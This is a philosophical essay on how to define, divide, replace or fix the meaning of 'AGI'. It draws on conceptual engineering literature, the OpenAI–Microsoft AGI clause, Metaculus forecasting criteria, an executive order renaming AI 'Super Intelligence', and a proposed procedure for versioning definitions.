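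### When a revised concept keeps its topic

Some changes of meaning are harmless. Chemists have redefined "acid" several times, and nobody objected that they had stopped studying acids. Belleri (2021) distinguishes inquiries that permit a change of meaning from those that don't, and thinks this distinction makes the charge of changing the subject much less serious. Researchers can let the meaning of "AGI" develop as they learn more. Ruth and Omar's bet doesn't permit this, because a change of meaning halfway through could change who wins.

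Herman Cappelen's *Fixing Language* (2018) gives a more general account, in which topics are coarser than meanings, so two people can discuss the same topic while meaning slightly different things. His evidence is how we report what people say. If Ruth and Omar both predict AGI by 2030, a journalist can write that they said the same thing, even if they define AGI differently. On this account, almost every definition of AGI, from the Charter's to the one based on ten abilities, keeps the same topic, since they all concern how machines compare with people.

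That seems too permissive. Belleri has since tested the idea on two definitions of torture. The United Nations' definition covers inflicting severe suffering to obtain information or to punish. The US Department of Justice once required pain at the level of death, organ failure or permanent impairment. If interrogators cause a prisoner's organs to fail, officials using either definition will report that he was tortured, and they seem to be saying the same thing. If he suffers terribly but recovers, their reports will contradict each other. Similarly, all the definitions of AGI cover a machine that can do everything, but they differ on one that does 60% of every job. Cappelen's test is therefore least reliable in borderline cases, which are the ones people argue about.

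Small changes to a definition can also add up to a change of topic. Suppose a company defines AGI as a machine that does at least 90% of paid work, and lowers the figure by one percentage point every year. Each definition seems to have the same topic as the one before, but after sixty years a machine that does 30% of paid work counts as AGI. Sameness of topic, like feeling equally warm, then holds between neighbours in the series but not between the two ends.

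Other philosophers look for continuity in a concept's function. Mathematicians need ordered pairs to meet one condition, that (x, y) = (z, w) only if x = z and y = w. The plain set {x, y} fails, because {1, 2} and {2, 1} are the same set. Kazimierz Kuratowski's definition of (x, y) as {{x}, {x, y}} meets the condition. For example, (1, 2) becomes {{1}, {1, 2}} and (2, 1) becomes {{2}, {1, 2}}, which are different sets. Hardly anyone had thought of a pair as a set of sets, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, W. V. Quine held that any definition that meets the condition is adequate. He thought philosophers should treat other troublesome expressions the same way, by finding each one's purpose and achieving it by other means.

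Prinzing (2018), in *The Revisionist’s Rubric*, argues that revising a concept does not change the subject if the old concept survives the revision. He regards concepts as tools for thinking that survive as long as they keep their function. Amie Thomasson likewise suggests that it might be better to distinguish concepts by their functions than by exactly which things they apply to.

But "AGI" has several functions. Goertzel uses it to name a direction for research, OpenAI's Charter uses it to say when a promise applies, and an accountant may use it to ask whether she will keep her job. Chollet's definition could serve Goertzel's purpose but not the accountant's, while a definition based on whether machines can replace workers could serve the accountant's but would give Goertzel little guidance. The function account therefore permits several successors to "AGI", none of which has to cover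 every use, and this is a good argument for dividing the word.

A replacement can serve the same function as the original concept and still change the topic. A government that planned to act when AGI arrived might decide instead to act when a company trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The new trigger would serve the same function, perhaps better, but nobody would call it a definition of AGI. Some functions also aren't worth preserving. If a company uses "AGI" mainly to attract investors, any definition that attracted them equally well would preserve the term's function.

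The function account does explain what was wrong with Nadia's 2%. People use "disempowerment" partly to warn one another while they can still act, and a score that hardly changes when the council loses control of the budget can't serve as that warning.

According to McPherson and Plunkett (2024), the objection to changing the topic is that it makes a "break" we should avoid. In arguments about AI, a break is objectionable when someone keeps relying on an old conclusion without the bridging premise it now needs.

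### Redefining a word or coining one

Chalmers (2020), in *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?*, compares giving an old word a new meaning with introducing a different word. People can in theory make the same claims either way, but the choice matters in practice because we have strong associations with particular words and some words have fixed roles in society. In his example, a state can create "civil unions" for same-sex couples, but the new term doesn't have the associations and legal roles of "marriage", so extending the old word achieves much more.

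Introducing a new word avoids the confusion of one word with several meanings. It also leaves its inventors less exposed to Strawson's objection that they are changing the subject, since they can agree that they are and say that the new subject is interesting and important. Getting other people to use a new word is difficult, but changing what a whole community means by an old one is usually harder.

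One compromise is to add a prefix to the old word, which keeps the connection with it but signals a difference. The philosopher Ned Block thought that "consciousness" covered several things, so he used "access consciousness" for one of them, roughly having information available for reasoning and speech. "Existential catastrophe" and "situational disempowerment" work the same way. However, a headline writer can easily leave out the prefix, and readers will then take the claim in the ordinary sense.

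"AGI" now has a role like that of "marriage", though a much smaller one, because OpenAI's promise to assist a rival depends on the word. OpenAI would change that promise if it redefined "AGI", but not if it introduced another term for its next goal.

Chalmers generally prefers to keep several concepts. One that is useless for some purposes may be useful for others, and he thinks few are so defective that we should drop them altogether. The old concept of AGI, for example, seems too vague for a contract but adequate for telling a stranger what OpenAI is trying to build.

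When two people use one word in different senses, they can add subscripts to it. If one defines freedom as the ability to do what you want and the other defines it differently, they can call the two things freedom₁ and freedom₂ and carry on. In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if the parties agree on the relevant facts and disagree only about the language for describing them. To test for this, they can stop using the disputed word and see whether they still disagree about anything.

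Ruth and Omar could use AGI₁ for a system that does the desk work of three-quarters of occupations, and AGI₂ for one that can do and learn any work a person can. In 2030 they would agree that AGI₁ exists and AGI₂ doesn't. They might still disagree about whether AGI₁ will lead to AGI₂ within five years, which is an empirical question. They might also disagree about which of the two deserves the name "AGI", a dispute about a word that still matters because money is at stake.

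### Four things to do with "AGI"

People who need a definite verdict can keep the word and give it a fixed definition. This suits a bet or a contract, where the parties can write the definition into the terms. It works less well in public, because readers bring their own meaning to a familiar word, and people often repeat a claim without its definition. An honest writer therefore has to restate the definition each time the verdict matters.

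Dividing the word into levels or senses makes the differences visible, but only levels are ordered. On the DeepMind grid's performance scale, a system that is Virtuoso across a given range of tasks is also Competent across it. By contrast, a system can meet one sense of the word without meeting another, since one that learns as efficiently as a person may so far have learned very little, and one with a vast range may learn slowly. In speech, descriptive labels such as "desk-work AGI" would also be easier to say and remember than subscripts such as AGI₁.

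Another option is to replace "AGI" with a narrower term. "Transformative AI" usually means AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition includes the effect, so an argument from "transformative AI exists" to a large change in society needs no bridging premise. But we can't be sure a system qualifies until the change is under way, so the term is unsuitable for an early warning. It also doesn't require generality, because a narrow system that produced cheap energy might qualify.

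The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses "automated coder" for a system that could take over all the coding in a leading AI company's project. It is much easier to check whether a system meets this definition, at least for people inside the company, and such a system could arrive early enough to serve as a warning. But we need more bridging premises to draw conclusions from its arrival. To infer that AI research will speed up, we have to assume that coding is a large part of what limits it. To infer that other jobs will disappear, we have to assume that skill at coding carries over to work where mistakes are harder to detect.

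The best choice depends on who is using the word. Legislators should probably use narrower terms, because they can name the ability or harm that concerns them without mentioning "AGI". Forecasters can keep the word if they publish the full definition with every forecast.

### The case for abandoning or demoting the word

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) that researchers who use the term appear to share a goal when they don't. They also think the promise of generality lets developers put off saying what a system is for and how to evaluate it. They want researchers to set more specific goals, pursue several kinds at once, and give more disciplines and communities a part in choosing them.

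This is a strong argument against AGI as a goal but not against "AGI" as a term. A seismologist can define a major earthquake and estimate its probability without wanting one. Several large companies say they are trying to build AGI, and their critics need a word for what the companies are pursuing. Specific goals can also obscure the important possibility that one system might meet all of them. A list of separate abilities, each with its own researchers and test, might leave nobody responsible for asking what happens when a single machine combines them.

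In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects will not change suddenly at any level of ability. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable and has immediate consequences, but firms take years or decades to reorganise their work around a new technology. An announcement that AGI exists would therefore give businesses and governments no particular reason to act that day.

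They are probably right about most of the economy, and their argument is a useful warning against expecting mass unemployment in the month after AGI is announced. It refutes the bridging premise that if AGI exists, everything is about to change. But a threshold can be useful without marking a sudden change, as the age of eighteen is in contract law. The argument from slow adoption is also weaker for some risks than for others. A company can use a new model in its own research on the day it finishes training it, and a criminal can use one without waiting for an industry to reorganise.

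In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Judah Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and their co-authors object to the word "general". They argue that humans are not general, since evolution fitted us for a limited range of tasks, and that a definition equating generality with human ability is therefore misleading. They propose that researchers aim instead for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to surpass people at anything important that people do and can also fill gaps where people have no ability.

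Few people who use "AGI" mean "general" in the strictest sense, in which even humans aren't general. A general practitioner, similarly, doesn't practise every kind of medicine. The emphasis on learning is an improvement for anyone interested in that sense of "AGI". The new name "superhuman adaptable intelligence" also removes old associations, but it leaves open which tasks count, because "anything important" is no more exact than the Charter's "most economically valuable work". Two people who disagreed about whether AGI existed could disagree in the same way about superhuman adaptable intelligence if only one of them thought plumbing was important.

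### Giving a verdict the wrong importance

If we keep one word for several definitions, we can easily show that a system meets an undemanding definition and then treat it as if it met a demanding one. Suppose every system that meets a demanding definition D also meets an undemanding definition E. Then any system that fails E also fails D, but a system that meets E may still fail D. If neither definition includes the other, we need further evidence to infer a verdict under one from a verdict under the other.

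Here is a short argument that makes this mistake:

1. AGI has existed since 2024.
2. People have not lost control of AGI.
3. So those who feared that people would lose control of AGI were wrong.

The first premise is true if "AGI" means the Emerging row of the DeepMind grid. Let us also grant that people have kept control of those systems. The fear in the conclusion, however, was mostly about machines that could outdo people at planning, persuasion and research. With E for the Emerging row and D for machines of that kind, the argument becomes:

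1. AGI_E has existed since 2024.
2. People have not lost control of AGI_E.
3. So people will not lose control of AGI_D.

The labels show that the argument is missing a premise, namely that if people can control systems in the Emerging row, they can also control machines that plan, persuade and do research better than people do. Someone might support this premise by showing that the methods for controlling models have worked equally well as the models became more capable. But the premise is what the two sides disagree about, and the original argument contained no evidence for it.

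A minister might make the opposite mistake. She says, correctly, that no machine can do every task people do, so AGI doesn't exist. She adds that a law against the dangers of AGI can wait until AGI exists, and concludes that existing systems don't need one. Her bridging premise is that a system that can't do every human task can't do anything such a law ought to prevent. Stating this premise makes it easy to refute with a single counterexample, such as a model that can't lay bricks but can tell a terrorist how to make a pathogen.

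## Getting a definition adopted and keeping it fixed

Ruth and Omar can agree on a definition in an afternoon. Getting investors, legislators and journalists to use "AGI" the same way would be much harder, and some philosophers doubt that anyone can do it deliberately.

### Whether anyone controls what a word means

In *Fixing Language*, Cappelen argues that meanings are largely beyond our control. As an externalist, he thinks that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head, such as the word's history, how experts use it and what the world contains. People in 1600 who asked for water were asking for H₂O, though nobody had heard of hydrogen. Cappelen thinks we understand these facts too poorly to predict how they will combine, so someone who publishes a better definition can't tell what effect it will have. He still thinks we should keep trying to improve meanings.

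An example from the philosopher Gareth Evans seems to support him. "Madagascar" was once a name for part of the African mainland, but Marco Polo misunderstood what he had heard and applied the name to the island. He meant to use it as other people did, and so did those who learned it from him, yet its reference changed.

Steffen Koch (2021), in *The Externalist Challenge to Conceptual Engineering*, accepts that nobody can change a meaning at will, but argues that a community can change one over a long period. If sustained use turned "Madagascar" into the island's name by accident, people could have made the same change on purpose. That seems right, but the process is too slow to help anyone whose forecast ends in 2030.

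Pinder (2021) thinks conceptual engineers should mainly aim to change speaker meaning, which is what a person means by a word on a particular occasion. If Ruth writes that by "AGI" she means a system that does the desk work of three-quarters of occupations, Omar can understand her claims about AGI, whatever the word means in English. Jorem (2021) similarly argues that an engineer rarely needs to change a whole language, because it can be enough for one community to adopt the new usage.

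Pinder and Jorem avoid Cappelen's problem by choosing an easier goal, which is enough for a bet but not for a headline. Even in a bet, Ruth's control is limited. She can stipulate what she means by "AGI", but the words in her definition, such as "competent" and "occupation", keep their existing meanings.

### Contracts, statutes and forecasting questions

A contract makes a stipulated definition binding on the people who sign it. They can define "AGI" as they like and change the definition whenever they all agree. But if they leave a word undefined or don't name a judge, they will have to argue about it later, when each side knows which answer it wants.

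A statute binds many more people, but its definitions usually apply only within that statute. American federal law, for example, defines "artificial intelligence" for one chapter of the US Code (Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*), and another statute can use the same term differently. Legislators can also borrow a definition from another law, but unless they specify the date of the version they are borrowing, courts may have to decide whether later amendments apply to the borrowed definition.

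Forecasting sites attach written criteria to each question so that people with different ideas of AGI can forecast the same event. Site staff decide the hard cases, and forecasters have to guess what the staff will decide.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

The meaning of "AGI" probably mattered most financially in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, which first invested in the company in 2019. According to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, OpenAI insisted on a clause under which Microsoft would lose its rights to later technology if OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI. The clause was meant to stop such an important technology from becoming one company's private property. But the contract didn't specify what AGI was, and OpenAI stood to gain from its own board's declaration.

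The 2023 investment round reportedly added a second trigger, which would end Microsoft's exclusive rights once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. The figure comes from press reports, not from the companies.

A profit threshold is a poor explicatum for "AGI" by the criterion of similarity. Under a $100 billion threshold, a company that earned that much from a narrow program for designing drugs would have AGI, but a company with a machine that could do any job would not if three rivals sold the same machine and competition kept profits low. The threshold is more exact than "AGI", though "could generate" requires a profit forecast, which is easy to dispute. It is fruitful for one purpose, dividing the returns, because it lets an investor earn a known amount before its rights end, but that purpose has little to do with keeping AGI out of private hands.

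In October 2025, the two companies announced in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. This dealt with the conflict of interest, since OpenAI could no longer decide alone, but the announcement didn't specify who would sit on the panel or what test they would apply. Experts who disagree about the meaning of "AGI" would have had to choose a definition themselves, and a great deal of money would have depended on their choice.

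The same announcement also made the panel's verdict less important by extending Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. The verdict would still have affected Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to confidential research methods.

In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI stated jointly that the definition of AGI and the process for recognising it were unchanged. Two months later they removed the AGI trigger from their agreement. Huxiu reports that Microsoft's licence now runs until 2032 and its revenue share until 2030, whether or not OpenAI declares AGI.

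A date is much better than any definition of AGI for a commercial agreement. Both sides know when it will come, and neither can bring it forward by training a model for a test. But a date doesn't serve the clause's original purpose. If OpenAI builds a machine in 2028 that can do every job, Microsoft will keep its licence for another four years.

At the launch of Astra in September 2026, a reporter asked Brockman whether he was formally declaring that OpenAI had achieved AGI. According to Huxiu, he replied that the term was no longer connected to the Microsoft agreement and was now more of a mission-level or spiritual concept. About a week earlier, Altman had told *Time* that the company wasn't quite there, but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. Around the same time, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the company was 80% of the way to AGI.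 Under the old clause, the board would have had to decide which view was the company's, but now its executives can disagree in public without affecting anyone's rights.

### Metaculus's two questions

The forecasting site Metaculus asks when someone will announce the first "weakly general" AI system and, in a separate question, the first general one. For each question, a single system has to pass four tests.

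| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Language and knowledge | Score 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | Score at least 75% in every subject of the MMLU exam, and 90% on average |
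| Mathematics and programming | Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS programming benchmark at the first attempt |
| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions |

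In a Turing test, judges try to tell a machine from a person by talking to both. A Winograd schema is a sentence such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", and the system has to work out whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase.

These criteria are far more exact than "AGI", but several have become hard to apply. The Loebner Prize, an annual Turing-test contest, was last held in 2019, and no program ever won the silver prize. Metaculus can accept another test because its wording is "of the type", but its staff have to decide which tests are similar enough.

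The limit on SAT exams excludes systems that have merely practised, which was Ruth's problem with definition B. But companies now train their models on a large part of the web and rarely publish a full list of the training data. A model could get full marks while nobody outside the company, and perhaps nobody inside it, could show that it had seen fewer than ten exams.

MMLU has a different fault, which is that some answers in its official key are wrong. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) found these and other errors in 57% of the virology questions it checked. A system that always answered correctly might therefore score below 75% in virology, while one that had memorised the key would pass.

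Requiring several tests makes a definition less likely to include a narrow system, but more likely to become unusable. Suppose that each of four tests has a 5% chance per year of lapsing, independently of the others. The probability that all four are still available after ten years is

0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13.

In 2022 and early 2023, as much better language models appeared, the median forecast for weakly general AI moved from roughly the early 2040s to the second half of the 2020s. The median forecast for the first general system moved from around the middle of the century to the early 2030s.

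The medians reflect when forecasters expect someone to run the tests, as well as when they expect machines to have these abilities. A forecaster may believe that the best current model could pass all four of the weaker tests but still give a date years away because she doubts that anyone will run them. A company, for example, has little commercial reason to test its office assistant on a video game from 1984.

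### Executive Order 14434

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, defines the new term as the technologies already covered by the statutory definition of AI. That definition includes any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people.

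The order therefore introduces a new word without a new concept. Zoologists did the opposite with "fish", keeping the word and changing what it covered. A program that a federal office uses to decide which letters are urgent counted as AI in August and counts as SI in October. "This office uses SI" now makes the same claim that "this office uses AI" made before, but a reader who doesn't know the definition may take the new sentence to mean much more.

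The stated reason for replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence" is that current systems far exceed what people imagined when the field got its name, and do more than imitate human intelligence. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* quotes a White House fact sheet that gives the same reason. A week earlier, Trump told the United Nations that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake" (MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*). Hindustan Times also describes the change as an attempt to improve public opinion of AI, at a time when 71% of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll wanted stricter guardrails.

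Critics object that "superintelligence" already has a meaning. Researchers generally use it for machines far more capable than people, which may not exist yet. In The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*, the ethicist Simon Coghlan says the term exaggerates what current systems can do and doubts that it will catch on, and the computer scientist Pedro Domingos calls it "just marketing". *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Wiley, warns of practical difficulties if federal terminology diverges from state laws and international standards.

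Six days before Trump signed the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill to ban artificial superintelligence permanently. They define it as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026)). On the day of the order, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose commitments concern frontier models. So within a week, nearly the same word stood for machines that surpass humanity, for the most advanced models, and for every program that meets the statutory definition of AI. Someone who mixed these senses could wrongly conclude that Sanders wants to ban software that sorts letters, or that the government already runs machines able to destroy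 humanity.

The order changes no statute, places no obligations on private companies and has no penalties, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Only Congress can change the statutory definition of AI, but Trump's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" that reflects the capabilities described in the order. If Congress replaced the definition of AI with such a definition, the change could affect which products fall under every law that relies on the old one. Press coverage up to 29 November doesn't mention a finished proposal, but the adviser may still have met the deadline, because the order doesn't require anyone to publish the text.

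Trump can direct federal agencies to follow the order, and Arnold & Porter report that the National Institute of Standards and Technology is already updating its communications. He has had less success outside the government. On 8 October, he posted that the White House considers anyone who uses the old term to be "THE ENEMY". On 28 November, he complained that a television host still used it, and wrote that the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make "Super Intelligence" mandatory. Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’* says the new term has failed to find acceptance, though Elon Musk corrected himself to "SI" at a White House event.

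The SEC has some authority to define terms for listed companies. But according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), a binding requirement would probably need a formal rule with a cost analysis, and could face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Neither the SEC nor the White House immediately gave details. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* reports objections to the government prescribing anyone's vocabulary. The journalist Billy Binion, for example, compared the plan to the language policing for which progressives are often criticised.

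These events fit Jorem's view that changing one community's usage is easier than changing a whole country's. They are weaker evidence against Koch, because two months is too short to test what a government could achieve over decades.

### How a fixed definition fails

A definition can stop being useful in at least four ways, even after everyone concerned has adopted it. The simplest is that people stop running its test, as happened with the Loebner Prize. Claims that use the definition still have a meaning, but there is no longer an accepted way to check them.

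Developers can also optimise for the test. Suppose that 10 of 100 systems have the general ability we care about, and all 10 would pass an exam. If 5 of the other 90 pass by luck, two-thirds of the systems that pass have the ability. Now suppose that developers train their systems for the exam, and 40 of those 90 pass. Then only 10 of the 50 systems that pass, or one in five, have the ability. If we defined AGI as passing the exam, all 50 are AGI, and the definition is as exact as before. The bridging premise from passing the exam to having the ability has failed, but nobody would notice this by rereading the definition.

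A third failure is that an interested party certifies the result, as OpenAI's board could have done under the original clause. Even an honest board that wants to announce AGI may read "most economically valuable work" generously without realising it. A more exact definition leaves less room for this, so independent judges matter more when the definition is vague.

Finally, people can move the threshold after they know the results. If a model scores 57% on some test, someone who wants to announce AGI can set the threshold at 55%, and someone who wants to deny it can set it at 60%. Either number might have been reasonable a year earlier. Researchers may have an honest reason to change a threshold, such as learning that the old one was too easy. But they can't use the new threshold to show that a forecast made under the old one was wrong.

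### A procedure for revising a definition

If nobody may change a definition, it will eventually depend on tests that no longer exist or no longer show what people hoped they would. People therefore need a way to revise definitions without changing the meaning of claims they have already made.

1. Number the versions. Each published claim should name the version it uses, as in "AGI v1 by 2030", and the full text of every version should stay available.
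2. Apply changes only to future cases. A bet, forecast or contract keeps the version in force when the parties made it, unless they all agree to change it.
3. Report old and new verdicts side by side, so that readers can see whether a verdict changed because of the system or because of the wording.
4. Name who decides whether a system meets the definition, who may revise it, and who can appeal. None of the people deciding should gain from a particular answer.

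Suppose that in 2026 Ruth bets Omar that a system will satisfy version 1 by 2030, which means passing the professional exams in most fields. In 2028 they discover that developers have been training models on the answers, so they write version 2, which requires the system to pass on unpublished questions, and Ruth makes the same bet on that. In 2030 the best system passes the published exams but fails on new questions. Ruth wins the first bet and loses the second. A newspaper that reported only one of these results would mislead its readers.

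The second rule needs care when the definition is part of a safety law. If a regulator finds that version 1 misses a dangerous kind of model, it should be able to apply version 2 to existing models from a certain date, not just to new ones. But it shouldn't fine a company for something that was allowed when version 1 applied. Executive Order 14434 takes a similar approach to documents, since agencies have to use the new term from now on but don't have to rewrite old regulations and contracts.

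The parties should also agree in advance what happens if a test disappears. They could cancel the bet, or let a named person choose the closest available substitute. That person should choose before learning how current systems perform on the candidates, because someone who knew the results would in effect be deciding who wins.

DAF-AGI's audit checks who certifies a verdict and whether anyone can appeal it, and most definitions in use don't adequately provide for either. Anyone the verdict affects should be able to appeal, within a fixed time, to someone other than the original judge. The grounds for appeal should be narrow. Omar could appeal if the examiner had miscounted the fields or accepted a leaked exam. If he objected that passing exams is a poor sign of intelligence, he would still have to pay Ruth and take the objection to whoever writes version 3.
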